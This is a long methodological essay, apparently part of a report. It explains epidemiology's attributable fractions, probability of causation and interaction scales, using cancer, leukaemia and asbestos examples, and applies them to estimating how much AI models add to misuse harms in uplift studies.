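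To find the cases counted twice, start with the one case in 12 that would have occurred with neither habit. Smoking without drinking adds 3 cases to that one, and drinking without smoking adds 2. These make 6, and the other 6 occur only when a person does both. Those 6 cases would have been prevented by removing either habit, so they belong to smoking's 9 and also to drinking's 8. (This breakdown assumes that neither habit ever prevents the cancer and that nobody completes two sufficient causes at once.)

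If the researchers had also asked about a gene that all 12 people needed in order to get the cancer, its attributable fraction would have been 100%, and the total would have risen to 242% without any more cases. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum "has no upper limit". No single fraction can exceed 100%, but the fraction for a necessary cause is always 100%. If a harm pathway has six steps, all necessary and none replaceable, each step has an attributable fraction of 100%, and the six add up to 600%.

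According to Benichou, the separate fractions for two causes are sure to add up to their joint fraction (the proportion of cases that removing both would prevent) if nobody is exposed to both causes, or if their effects on risk simply add. Neither condition fits a pathway whose steps all depend on one another. Saracci and Vineis (2007) write in *Disease proportions attributable to environment* that if researchers knew every cause of a disease, and some of those causes worked together, the fractions would have to add up to more than 100%. They call this probably the "most easily forgotten property" of the measure.

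### The dispute over occupational cancer

People forgot this point in a well-known 1970s argument about how much cancer was caused by work. Most published estimates for the United States were between 1% and 5%, and a few ran as high as 15%. Then Bridbord, Decoufle and colleagues (1978), in *Estimates of the Fraction of Cancer in the United States*, put the figure for the coming decades at 20% or more and wrote that national statistics were consistent with 20–40%. They worked at three federal health institutes, so their estimate attracted attention.

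Bridbord and colleagues had already criticised earlier estimates for assuming that each cancer has one cause. One estimate had treated lung cancer as non-occupational because cigarettes caused 90% of it. But asbestos and smoking act together, and most of the lung cancers attributable to asbestos were probably attributable to smoking as well. Anyone who attributed them to smoking alone would miss the role of asbestos. Bridbord's group warned that a major public health disaster could develop unnoticed in this way.

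Critics of the report nevertheless repeated the mistake. According to Rothman and Greenland, the critics subtracted the percentages of cancer due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on from 100%, and found that far less than 40% remained for occupational exposures. The subtraction is invalid because an occupational exposure can contribute to a cancer that smoking also helped to cause.

*The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* attributes 41.7% of cancer deaths in 2023 to the modifiable risk factors in its model, taken together. Another factor's share could still be larger than the remaining 58.3%. Benichou explains that the remainder is the share of deaths that would still occur without the known factors, and a new factor could contribute to those deaths and also to some of the 41.7%.

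The 1978 estimate was still flawed, even though its critics had made a bad argument against it. For five workplace substances, Bridbord and colleagues had multiplied the excess risk found in published studies by the number of workers exposed and the usual rate of the cancer. According to the Cato Institute's *Politicians Make Bad Scientists*, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto objected that the studied workers had had extremely high exposures for many years, whereas the multiplication covered everyone with any exposure. They thought the resulting estimates were "more than ten times too large". Bridbord and colleagues had mentioned that many workers might be less exposed than those in the studies, but published the figures anyway. *Occupation and cancer in Britain* (Rushton, Bagga and colleagues, 2010) later gave a far lower estimate, attributing 5.3% of British cancer deaths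 in 2005 to occupation.

Both mistakes have counterparts in AI, although this parallel is an interpretation. An evaluator who reasons that human intent and materials explain nearly all of a harm, leaving little for the model, is subtracting as the critics did. An evaluator who multiplies the effect from an uplift study by the model's total number of users makes the error that Doll and Peto found, because few of those users resemble the study's participants or have the other necessary causes in place.

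### Yellow shanks

Rothman and Greenland use an old example about poultry to argue that overlapping fractions are not a defect that a better measure would repair. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks (lower legs) if they eat yellow corn. The trait requires both the right genes and the right feed.

One farmer keeps several strains of chickens and feeds them all yellow corn. Only one strain develops yellow shanks, so this farmer considers the trait genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain and gives some birds yellow corn and others white. Only those fed yellow corn develop yellow shanks, so this farmer considers the trait environmental. Each farmer is right about what made the difference on their own farm. But the trait depends entirely on genes and entirely on feed, and Rothman and Greenland see "no reasonable way" to allocate part of the causation to either.

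An uplift study is like the second farm. The researchers give every participant a laboratory but only half of them a model, so only the model can cause a systematic difference between the groups. If they instead gave everyone the model and only half of them a laboratory, any systematic difference would be due to the laboratory. Neither experiment could show how much of a success is due to the model and how much to the laboratory, because a participant who needed both would have failed with only one.

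In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2006) rejects the reading that a fraction of 25% means the factor explains a quarter of the disease. One reason is that when removing either of two causes would have prevented a case, choosing one over the other is often arbitrary. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne argued in 1978 that dividing up causation is meaningless when several factors jointly determine an outcome. Levine adds that a large fraction may only reflect a broad definition of the exposure. Being over 15, for example, could have an attributable fraction of 100% for breast cancer. By the same logic, "use of a computer" would have a higher fraction than "use of this model" for almost any modern crime, but would be less informative to an evaluator.

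On the other reading, the fraction is the proportion of cases that would disappear if the cause were removed. Levine accepts this reading only if someone can specify an intervention that would remove the excess risk and change nothing else. Dieting and liposuction would both reduce obesity, but they would not prevent the same number of deaths. For a model, "removing the cause" might mean withdrawing the product, making it refuse certain questions, or banning one user. These could easily prevent different numbers of cases, so a fraction is incomplete without a specified intervention.

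### Making the shares add up

A total of 142% is awkward for anyone dividing a budget, and epidemiologists have devised several ways to avoid it. Each adds a rule that does not come from the data.

The statisticians Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed sequential attributable fractions in 1995. The analyst imagines removing the causes one at a time and credits each with the further cases that its removal prevents. Benichou works through an example from a French study of oesophageal cancer, using figures not adjusted for other factors. Removing heavier drinking (at least 40 grams of alcohol a day) would prevent 70.9% of cases, and then removing heavier smoking (at least 10 grams of tobacco a day) would prevent another 15.3%. If the analyst removes heavier smoking first, it is credited with 32.4% and heavier drinking with 53.8%. The total is 86.2% in either order, but smoking's share is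 more than twice as large when it is removed first.

Sequential fractions show how much a further measure would achieve after earlier ones have succeeded. They assume an order for removing the causes, and whoever chooses that order has to justify it. A government that has already decided to act on alcohol has a reason to put alcohol first, but a company might put its own product last to make that product's share look small.

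Average attributable fractions avoid choosing an order for removing the causes by averaging over every possible order. The Shapley values in the cybersecurity risk model mentioned earlier use the same rule. In the French data, this gives drinking about 62% and smoking about 24%. The division is fair if fairness means treating every order as equally relevant. But no prevention programme removes causes in an average order, so these figures do not predict what any programme would achieve.

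Even when the order of removal is fixed, removing one cause may change others. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, give the example of exercise, which affects stroke partly through blood pressure. They therefore define the fractions by comparing imaginary populations in which the removed factors had never existed, and let each removal alter whatever depends on it. They averaged the fractions for ten stroke risk factors over 10,000 simulated random orders, and the averages added up to 88.6%. Physical inactivity received 19.5% when they counted its indirect effects and 16.5% when they didn't. They acknowledge that these numbers rely on an assumed diagram of what causes what, with no important common cause left out. That is a lot to assume even for stroke, which researchers have studied in many thousands of patients, and there is no comparable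 body of AI misuse cases against which to check such a diagram.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) instead gives combinations of causes their own shares. It starts from published fractions of global oesophageal cancer deaths attributed to each risk factor: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass index and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%, which seems to leave no room for any other cause.

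Lee and Wu calculate a combination's share by multiplying the fractions of the factors in it by one minus the fraction of each factor left out. Smoking alone gets 0.391 × 0.682 × 0.810 × 0.814 × 0.927, or 16.3%. The five factors acting singly account for 41.9% of deaths, and their combinations account for about 32.7%. They attribute the remaining 25.4% to causes outside the list.

Smoking's share is 16.3% rather than 39.1% because the smaller figure omits every death in which smoking acted with another listed factor. Adding those deaths back gives 39.1%, the proportion of deaths that removing smoking would prevent. Lee and Wu make this point about oral cancer in Taiwan, where they assign 18.5% of men's deaths from the disease to chewing betel quid alone and 27.1% to betel quid and smoking together. Eliminating betel quid would prevent both groups of deaths, or 45.6%.

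Lee and Wu's method divides deaths among types of sufficient cause. The short formula needs six assumptions, all of which Lee and Wu say are difficult to check. Two look especially doubtful for oesophageal cancer: that the factors multiply one another's effects exactly, and that people's exposures are independent. In their Taiwanese figures, 17% of men both smoked and used betel quid, compared with about 10% if the two habits were unrelated. For Taiwan they used a longer formula that does not assume independence. They also leave open how the causes in a combination should share its weight, which was the original problem.

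Applied to Rothman and Greenland's 12 cases among people who smoke and drink, the conventions give these results:

| Convention | Smoking | Drinking | The two jointly | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fractions | 75% | 67% | not separated | 8% |
| Sequential, smoking removed first | 75% | 17% | not separated | 8% |
| Sequential, drinking removed first | 25% | 67% | not separated | 8% |
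| Average of the two orders | 50% | 42% | not separated | 8% |
| Lee and Wu's division | 25% | 17% | 50% | 8% |

Every row except the first adds up to 100%, and all five describe the same cases and mechanisms. Smoking's share ranges from 25% to 75% depending on how the six cases that needed both habits are assigned. The average fractions split those six equally, but nothing about the cancers makes an equal split more accurate than any other. *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions* makes a similar point about American county health rankings, which give social and economic factors a weight of 40% and medical care 20%. It argues that such weights are acceptable for ranking if users say openly that they are value judgements.

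### "The human did most of it"

Suppose that 20 harms occur among people who used a model, and that 5 of them would have occurred without it. The model's attributable fraction is 15 out of 20, or 75%. None of the 20 would have occurred if the people involved had not intended harm, so the fraction for human intent is 100%. Neither fraction reduces the other. Bridbord and colleagues likewise wrote that their own estimates "do not diminish the importance of other contributing factors" such as smoking and diet.

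People who object that "the human did most of it" may mean that the human completed five of the six steps, or worked for months while the model answered a few questions. The formula uses neither fact. The model's fraction depends on how often the harm would have occurred without its help, so one short, indispensable answer can give it a larger fraction than months of replaceable assistance.

The objection has more force if it means that the human could have managed the sixth step too, which is a claim about R0. If 15 of the 20 harms would have occurred without the model, the model's fraction falls to 25%. An evaluator can look for evidence of this, such as how a control group performs, but can't establish it by counting the steps each party completed.

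Record-keeping can also hide a contributor. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* criticises the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates the world's health losses, for assigning each loss to a single "proximal" cause, which makes the causes falsely appear independent. A register of AI incidents that followed the same rule would presumably attribute every harm to a human attacker and none to AI models, no matter how many of the harms had depended on them.

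Because the causes overlap, adding up the harms that controlling each one would prevent can overstate the total. In the invented example, removing the model would prevent 15 of the 20 harms. If all 20 also required a certain material, controlling that material would prevent all of them. Doing both would still prevent only 20, so a developer and a regulator who each claimed full credit would count 15 harms twice. These counts don't divide blame, which courts and moral philosophers may assign by other rules.

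### When there are no cases to count

All of these calculations require observed cases. Smoking and drinking have caused enough cancers for researchers to compare rates, but there may never have been a case involving a model for the most extreme harms that evaluators worry about. If there are none, the observed values of R1 and R0 are both zero. The fraction is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so reporting it as 0% would be wrong.

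Evaluators can calculate a model's share of an outcome they can count. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% with the models' help, so roughly 70% of the assisted novices' right answers were attributable to the models. The models' share of harms would be the same only if harms rose in proportion to right answers, and nothing in the trial is a reason to expect that.

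The alternative is to put estimated risks into the formula. If experts judged that a model raised the yearly probability of some catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 (again, invented figures), the fraction would be one third. This fraction describes the expected number of catastrophes over many similar years, and it is only as good as the two guesses behind it. It also doesn't show the size of the danger, because a rise from 2 in a billion to 3 in a billion gives one third as well. Saracci and Vineis give a similar warning about ordinary diseases, where a small fraction of a common disease can represent more cases than a large fraction of a rare one. For a catastrophe, the difference between the two probabilities matters more to a decision than their ratio, so an evaluator who publishes the fraction should also publish both probabilities.

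## Did the model make the harm possible or only bring it forward?

The formulas in the previous section count a case only if it would not have occurred without the cause, so they give a model no share of a harm that it only brought forward within the period. An example is the harm caused by the actor in the first section, who could have learned the same thing from an acquaintance a month later. Giving the model no share may be suitable for deciding whether to withdraw it, but seems wrong as an account of what led to the harm. Epidemiologists faced the same problem when courts and legislators began using attributable fractions to compensate people for harmful exposures. They found that the term "attributable fraction" covered at least two different quantities.

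### Three types of case

*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) starts with a group of former soldiers who were exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Some of them later develop leukaemia. The fraction of cases "attributable" to the test could include every case to which the radiation contributed, or only the cases that would not have occurred without it.

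To separate these meanings, they fix a period that starts at the exposure, such as 20 years, and sort the exposed people who become cases within it into three types:

- Type 0: the exposure played no part, and the case occurred exactly when it would have occurred anyway.
- Type 1: the exposure brought the case forward, but the person would still have become a case before the period ended.
- Type 2: without the exposure, the person would not have become a case within the period. The disease would have come later or never.

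M is the total number of cases under study, A1 is the number that the exposure only brought forward, and A2 is the number of excess cases. The excess fraction is A2/M. The etiologic fraction is (A1 + A2)/M, because etiologic cases include both the excess cases and those only brought forward.

Gatto and Campbell restate this in component-cause terms. An etiologic case is someone whose disease came from a sufficient cause that included the exposure. If that person would also have completed a sufficient cause that did not include the exposure before the period ended, the case is etiologic but not excess. Gatto and colleagues consider such overlap inevitable and expect more of it where there are more sufficient causes. This probably applies to a determined actor who has several ways to fill each gap.

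### Why a comparison group cannot separate them

Greenland and Robins give two versions of the leukaemia example. In both, 24 exposed people develop leukaemia within 20 years, none of them in the first five years and six in the last five. In one version, the radiation "ages" everyone by five years, so each case occurs five years early. Without the radiation, the six people who fell ill in the last five years would still have been free of leukaemia at year 20, and the other 18 would have developed it by then, but five years later than they did.

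In the other version, the radiation causes mutations that lead to leukaemia in six people and does nothing to anyone else. The remaining 18 cases are unrelated to the test.

| | Every case arrives five years early | Six new cases, no effect on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure played no part (A0) | 0 | 18 |
| Brought forward within the period (A1) | 18 | 0 |
| No case in the period without exposure (A2) | 6 | 6 |
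| Excess fraction | 6/24 = 25% | 6/24 = 25% |
| Etiologic fraction | 24/24 = 100% | 6/24 = 25% |

A perfect comparison group of unexposed people would have 18 cases by year 20 in either version. Subtracting 18 from 24 gives the six excess cases. But the 18 cases are the sum of A0 and A1, and researchers can't tell from the total how many belong to each. A larger study would only estimate the same total more precisely. To divide it, researchers need to know how radiation produces leukaemia.

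The timing of the cases can set a lower bound on the etiologic fraction. Suppose (an invented detail) that nine of the 24 cases had occurred by year 10, when the comparison group had none. If the radiation never delays or prevents leukaemia, it must have contributed to at least those nine cases, so the etiologic fraction is at least 37.5%. Robins and Greenland (1989), in *Estimability and estimation of excess and etiologic fractions*, report that such comparisons yield simple lower and upper bounds, but that an exact figure usually requires assumptions that cannot be tested against the data. Estimating the excess fraction, by contrast, requires little more than a sound study.

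Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, a guide to the methods, warns that researchers often want an etiologic fraction but have probably calculated an excess fraction. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a workplace allergen that causes asthma. Some workers would eventually have developed asthma without the allergen. The usual formulas don't count workers whose asthma the allergen only brought forward, so they generally underestimate its causal role by an unknown amount.

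### What a deadline does to the count

Whether a case is an excess case depends on the period over which cases are counted. Greenland and Robins use a deliberately absurd example, the Americans born in 1860 who developed overt rabies. Before modern life support, overt rabies killed everyone who had it, so its etiologic fraction for their deaths is 100%. But all of them would have died within 120 years of infection anyway, so the excess fraction over that period is zero. Over one month, it would be close to 100%, since few of them would otherwise have died that month.

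Uplift trials have deadlines too. A participant who finishes a task in week 6 with a model and would have finished in week 10 without it is an excess case if the trial ends at week 8. If it ends at week 12, the same person is a success that the model only brought forward. The table adds three more invented participants, with "case" meaning a success:

| Participant | Finishes with the model | Would finish without it | Status at week 8 | Status at week 12 |
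|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Week 6 | Week 10 | Excess case | Brought forward |
| B | Week 3 | Week 5 | Brought forward | Brought forward |
| C | Week 11 | Never | Not yet a case | Excess case |
| D | Week 7 | Week 7 | Model played no part | Model played no part |

By week 8, three of the four people have succeeded with the model, and two would have succeeded without it. By week 12, all four have succeeded with the model, and three would have succeeded without it. A large trial of people like these would find one extra success per four participants at either deadline. At week 8 the extra success is A, who would have finished by week 12 without the model. At week 12 it is C, who could never have finished without it. Extending a trial can therefore lower the measured benefit, as people like A in the control group catch up, or raise it, as people like C finish with the model.

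This matters for the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which participants with models progressed faster but did not consistently complete more tasks. A longer trial would show the control group catching up if most of its participants were only a few weeks behind, or the model group pulling ahead if they were stuck. The data can't distinguish these possibilities because almost no one had completed the full sequence by the last day. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, and that future trials may need to run longer.

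Hong and colleagues also found that the model group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, but this figure can't be read as time saved by people who would have succeeded anyway. It is a difference in restricted mean survival time, which here is the average time participants spent without a success before the trial ended. Someone who never succeeded counts as waiting until the last day, so the figure combines people who finished sooner with people who finished only because they had a model. Times did not differ significantly for the core sequence or for any other task. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so the researchers treat these times as a sign of general efficiency.

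The model group submitted its first requests for laboratory materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate, so some of that speed may have been of little value.

Outside a trial, an attacker can still face a deadline, because they may run out of money, lose interest or get caught. If the police would have arrested participant A in week 9, then finishing in week 6 made the difference between success and failure, however long the trial ran. On this interpretation, an evaluator can't dismiss a finding of "only faster" without some idea of what would have happened to the attacker during the time saved.

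### When the model helps some people and misleads others

The discussion so far has assumed that the exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone, which epidemiologists call monotonicity. Gatto and colleagues defend this as a reasonable simplification because some risk factors satisfy it. It is doubtful for a language model that gives wrong answers, as those in the laboratory trial often did, because a participant who trusted a wrong answer could have failed at something they would have got right with a search engine.

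In an invented trial, suppose that 100 people would divide as follows:

| Number of people | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Succeed | Succeed |
| 10 | Succeed | Fail |
| 6 | Fail | Succeed |
| 78 | Fail | Fail |

Without the model, 12 people succeed. The model helps 10 others succeed but misleads 6 of the 12 into failing, so 16 succeed with it. The trial shows a gain of 4, which could also result from helping 4 people and misleading none, or from other pairs of numbers that differ by 4.

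The attributable fraction calculated from the trial is 4 out of 16, or 25%. Yet 10 of the 16 people who succeeded with the model, or 62.5%, would have failed without it. When monotonicity fails, the usual formula undercounts even the excess cases, because it subtracts the people the model misled from the people it helped.

Someone deciding whether to withdraw this model needs the net figure, since withdrawal would prevent 10 successes and allow 6 others. The separate figures matter for predicting what a better model would do. If the next version stopped misleading people and changed nothing else, the 6 would succeed with or without it, and the measured gain would rise from 4 to 10. An evaluator who had assumed monotonicity would conclude that the model had become far more helpful, even though it helped the same 10 people as before.

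Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so a person's success may depend partly on luck. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that exposure never lowers anyone's *chance* of the outcome, which suits this situation better. Data can contradict this assumption, for example if the outcome is less common among people assigned to the exposure. But a positive average effect doesn't confirm it, as the invented trial shows. Even where the assumption holds, the paper derives only a range for the probability that exposure makes the difference.

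### From a group to a single case

Suppose the person responsible for a harm used a model. Lawyers and statisticians call the probability that the model caused this particular harm the "probability of causation". *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) uses the example of Ann, who has a headache, to explain why an experimental trial seldom answers such a question.

In a hypothetical trial, 30% of people who take aspirin recover, compared with 12% of those who don't. If Ann resembles the participants and is deciding whether to take aspirin, these figures are all she needs. If she has already taken it and recovered, the question is whether she would have recovered without it, which the trial can't establish for any individual.

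The percentages still limit the probability that aspirin caused Ann's recovery. Let x be the proportion of people who recover with aspirin but would not recover without it. x is at most 30%, because only 30% recover with aspirin, and at least 18%, because at most 12% of people could have recovered anyway. The probability that aspirin caused Ann's recovery is x divided by 30%, so it is between 60% and 100%. If aspirin never prevents a recovery, the probability is exactly 60%, which is also what the attributable fraction formula gives. If aspirin prevents recovery in everyone who would have recovered without it, the probability is 100%.

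*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) shows that the attributable fraction equals the probability that a case would not have occurred without the exposure only if nothing else explains the difference between the exposed and unexposed groups and the exposure never prevents a case (monotonicity). Without monotonicity, the fraction is only a lower bound on that probability.

In the laboratory trial, about 69% of the model group succeeded at growing cells, compared with about 55% of the control group. The same method gives a probability between about 20% and 65%, before allowing for chance, that a randomly chosen participant who succeeded with a model would have failed without it during those eight weeks. These figures don't show whether the model was more likely than not to have made the difference. They also leave out anyone whom the model only sped up.

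A real user also differs from a trial participant in having chosen to use the model. Dawid and colleagues point out that an onlooker who sees Ann take aspirin may infer that her headache is unusually bad, in which case the trial's 12% is too high for her. Likewise, a person who turns to a model for help may have already failed without it, or may be good at finding help of every kind. These possibilities would shift the probability in opposite directions.

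Records of what people do when they can choose whether to take aspirin would help determine the probability of causation. The trial implies that only 12% of people would recover without aspirin. If the records showed that 12% of all headache sufferers skipped the aspirin and recovered, then everyone who could recover without it must have skipped it. Everyone who took aspirin and recovered would therefore have recovered because of it, and the probability of causation would be 100%. For AI misuse, the equivalent would be a reliable count of people who tried to cause the same harm without a model and succeeded. Such a count is unlikely to exist for the most extreme harms.

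### The rule that the risk must double

In civil cases, a claimant usually has to show that something is more likely than not. Some American courts have turned this into a rule about relative risk, another name for the risk ratio. If the relative risk is above 2, more than half of the exposed cases are excess cases, so a typical claimant's illness was probably due to the exposure. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in a manual for judges, describe this reasoning and the assumptions behind it. (A fourth edition of the manual appeared at the end of 2025, with every chapter revised or rewritten.)

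Using a study's relative risk to estimate the probability that an exposure caused a claimant's disease assumes, among other things, that the claimant resembles the people in the study, that the exposure protects nobody, and that it did not merely accelerate a disease that would have come anyway. Green and colleagues write that for most chronic diseases of adulthood, studies can't distinguish acceleration from new disease. They add that where acceleration occurs, the relative risk will understate the probability that the exposure played a part.

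In the leukaemia examples, 24 cases were observed and 18 expected, a relative risk of 1.33, so a court that required a doubling of risk would reject all 24 claims. If the radiation caused six new cases, each claimant has a 25% chance of being one of the six, and rejecting the claims at least follows from the standard of proof. But if the radiation brought every leukaemia forward by five years, it harmed all 24 people, and the court would wrongly reject every claim.

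In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) wrote that using the attributable fraction as the probability of causation without qualification was one of the most common errors experts make, and that it had entered both precedents and legislation. A relative risk above 2 does support a probability of causation above 50% if the study is sound and the claimant is typical. But a relative risk below 2 doesn't by itself settle whether causation is more likely than not, as *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking, points out.

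Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on a lawyer's blog, argues that the objection about acceleration may be unfounded because epidemiologists can calculate relative risks within specific periods after exposure. The timing of cases can raise the lower bound, as it did in the leukaemia example, but it doesn't remove the problem. Greenland and Robins describe an exposure that halves everyone's remaining life in a population whose death rate is constant over time. The exposure then doubles the death rate in every period, which suggests a 50% probability that it caused any given death. But it hastened every death, so the etiologic fraction is 100%. The excess fraction, counted at the average survival time of unexposed people, is 27%.

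Courts have not applied the rule uniformly. Green and colleagues report that a few accept a relative risk below 2 when other evidence points to the exposure as the cause. For example, if genes account for half of a disease's usual cases and a claimant doesn't carry them, a relative risk just above 1.5 might be enough. In England, the Supreme Court discussed a "doubles-the-risk" test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* without settling its status. Laleng and Feeny (2021) observe in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* that lawyers have continued to refer to it.

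The leukaemia and cell-growing figures give an evaluator good reasons against borrowing the rule and counting a model as a probable cause only if it at least doubles people's success rate. The rule is especially unsuited to showing that a model was *not* a cause, which is what a developer would most likely want to use it for.

### Prevention and responsibility

The case for the excess fraction is that it matches the decision policymakers usually face. If a regulator wants to know how many harms over the next five years would not happen without a model, harms that would happen in that period anyway are irrelevant. Greenland and Robins recommend it when all that matters is whether an outcome occurs by a certain time. Their example is the effect of oxytocin, a drug used in labour, on deaths during delivery. Hastening a death that was certain to occur before delivery ended would not count against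 the drug.

The excess fraction is a poor measure of causal responsibility. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier at the Somme killed by a machine-gun bullet ten seconds before a shell explodes in the same trench. The bullet caused his death even if the shell would have killed him, but a count of excess deaths over the whole day would leave it out. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts' definition of a cause also covers exposures without which the event would have happened later. The etiologic fraction fits that definition, so an investigator asking what part a model played in a harm would want to use it.

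The etiologic fraction has the weakness of ignoring how much time the exposure took away. Tay-Sachs disease kills in early childhood, while people with the gene for Huntington's disease usually live well into adulthood, yet the etiologic fraction for early death is close to 100% for both. Similarly, a model that saved an attacker ten seconds and one that saved ten years would both count as causes. Even in law, a defendant can cause a harm without owing full damages for it. Green and colleagues write that a defendant who only hastened someone's chronic back pain owes less than one who caused a lifetime of it.

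The excess fraction is the better choice for deciding whether to release or restrict a model, provided that the evaluator states the period. The etiologic fraction is the right measure for an inquiry into a harm that has already occurred, but the evidence will often support only a range. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring it directly, for example as the average years of life lost. The equivalent for a model would be the average time by which it brings a harm forward. Defenders could otherwise use that time to prepare vaccines, fix software or find the attacker.

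A good comparison group is enough to estimate how much time a model saves its users on average, but not how much it saved a particular attacker. Even if the average in a trial were a month, the model could have saved one attacker a day or ten years.

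## How much does a model's help depend on what the user already has?

The same model can help one person more than another. A chemist may need it for a single fact, while a beginner may need help with nearly everything and still lack a laboratory. An uplift study that reports one average for all its participants doesn't show whether the model helps skilled people more, unskilled people more, or both about equally. Epidemiologists face the same problem, which they call interaction, when they study smokers who have also worked with asbestos. They can reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they compare effects by subtraction or by division.

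### Adding effects and multiplying them

Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, use an illustrative table of the risk of lung cancer over ten years, in cases per 1,000 people:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 1 | 5 |
| Smoker | 10 | 35 |

Asbestos alone adds 4 cases per 1,000 people to the background risk of 1, and smoking alone adds 9. If the effects added up, people with both exposures would have a risk of 14 per 1,000. Their actual risk is 35 per 1,000, which is 21 higher.

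Additive interaction is a joint effect of two causes that differs from the sum of their separate effects on risk. Let R11 be the risk with both causes, R10 and R01 the risks with only one of them, and R00 the risk with neither. The additive interaction is then:

R11 − R10 − R01 + R00

An analyst could also compare ratios. Asbestos alone multiplies the background risk by 5 and smoking alone multiplies it by 10. If the effects multiplied, people with both exposures would have 5 × 10 = 50 times the background risk, but they have 35 times. Multiplicative interaction is a departure from this product, usually measured as RR11 / (RR10 × RR01), where each RR is a risk divided by R00. A value of 1 means no multiplicative interaction, and here the value is 35/50, or 0.7. The joint effect is more than additive but less than multiplicative, so one analyst could correctly report a positive interaction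 on the additive scale and another a negative interaction on the multiplicative scale.

The same thing happens in real data. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use figures from a 1986 study in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The interaction is positive on the additive scale (about 3 percentage points) but negative on the multiplicative scale (a ratio of 0.78, where 1 would mean no interaction). They also point out that if both causes have any effect, there must be interaction on at least one of the two scales. Saying only that two causes "interact" therefore adds little to saying that both matter.

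Researchers often have risk ratios without the risks themselves, especially when they start from people who are already ill. Three measures let them detect additive interaction from the ratios:

| Measure | Formula | Value if there is no additive interaction | Value in Pearce and Greenland's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) | RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1 | 0 | 35 − 10 − 5 + 1 = 21 |
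| Attributable proportion due to interaction | RERI / RR11 | 0 | 21/35 = 60% |
| Synergy index | (RR11 − 1) / [(RR10 − 1) + (RR01 − 1)] | 1 | 34/13 = about 2.6 |

The RERI is the additive interaction divided by the background risk. It is the same number as the 21 extra cases per 1,000 only because the background risk in this table is 1 per 1,000. The attributable proportion is the share of the risk among people exposed to both causes that is due to the interaction. The synergy index is the excess risk from both causes combined, divided by the sum of their separate excess risks.

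The 60% does not belong to either exposure. As with smoking and drinking, the separate attributable fractions overlap, since removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25. (The second figure is 71%, although Pearce and Greenland's manuscript prints it as 61%.)

The size of a RERI is also hard to compare between populations. In an example from VanderWeele and Knol, the additive interaction is 2 percentage points among both men and women, but the RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women, because women's background risk is half that of men. The sign of a RERI shows whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, but its size doesn't show how many extra cases there are.

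### Which scale should guide a decision?

Epidemiologists usually prefer the additive scale for public health decisions because it reflects the number of cases. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in people without a certain gene variant and from 4% to 9% in people with it. The risk ratio is higher for people without the variant (2.5 against 2.25), so a doctor who relied on it would treat them first, even though 100 doses would cure only three more people in that group, compared with five more in the other.

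The smoking and asbestos data have the same pattern. Asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by about 6 and a smoker's by less than 5, yet it adds about 0.6 percentage points to the non-smoker's risk and 3.6 to the smoker's. Clearing asbestos from smokers' homes first would therefore save more lives than starting with non-smokers' homes. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) gives a related reason for adding effects rather than multiplying them. If two risk factors together put more people in hospital than they would if their separate effects were simply added, health services have to treat the extra patients.

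A constant ratio can be falsely reassuring. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of a blood clot by roughly the same amount whether or not a woman carries a gene variant called factor V Leiden. But carriers start with about seven times the risk, so the pill adds about seven times as many clots per woman among them. Someone who compared only the ratios would find almost no difference between the two groups, and might wrongly conclude that the pill is no more dangerous for carriers than for other women.

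One reason to use ratios is convenience, since standard software for yes-or-no outcomes reports multiplicative interaction automatically. VanderWeele and Knol suspect that this convenience explains much of current practice. In a sample of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, 61% examined interaction or differences between subgroups, but only one reported an additive measure.

A better reason is that ratios may vary less from place to place. In one review of 125 meta-analyses (studies that combine earlier studies), the risk difference varied detectably between studies in 47% of the meta-analyses, and the odds ratio did in 35%. If ratios really are more stable, a ratio from one population would be a better guide to another than a difference would. But VanderWeele and Knol warn that the gap may only reflect how easily statistical tests detect each kind of variation. Ratios have also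 helped to establish causes. In 1959, researchers found that smoking stood out as a risk for lung cancer when they compared ratios, while the differences in risk looked similar for several diseases.

VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both additive and multiplicative interaction and, where possible, all four risks, from which a reader can calculate either measure. For an evaluator deciding whether to release a model, the additive scale seems more relevant because the decision concerns how many more harms would occur.

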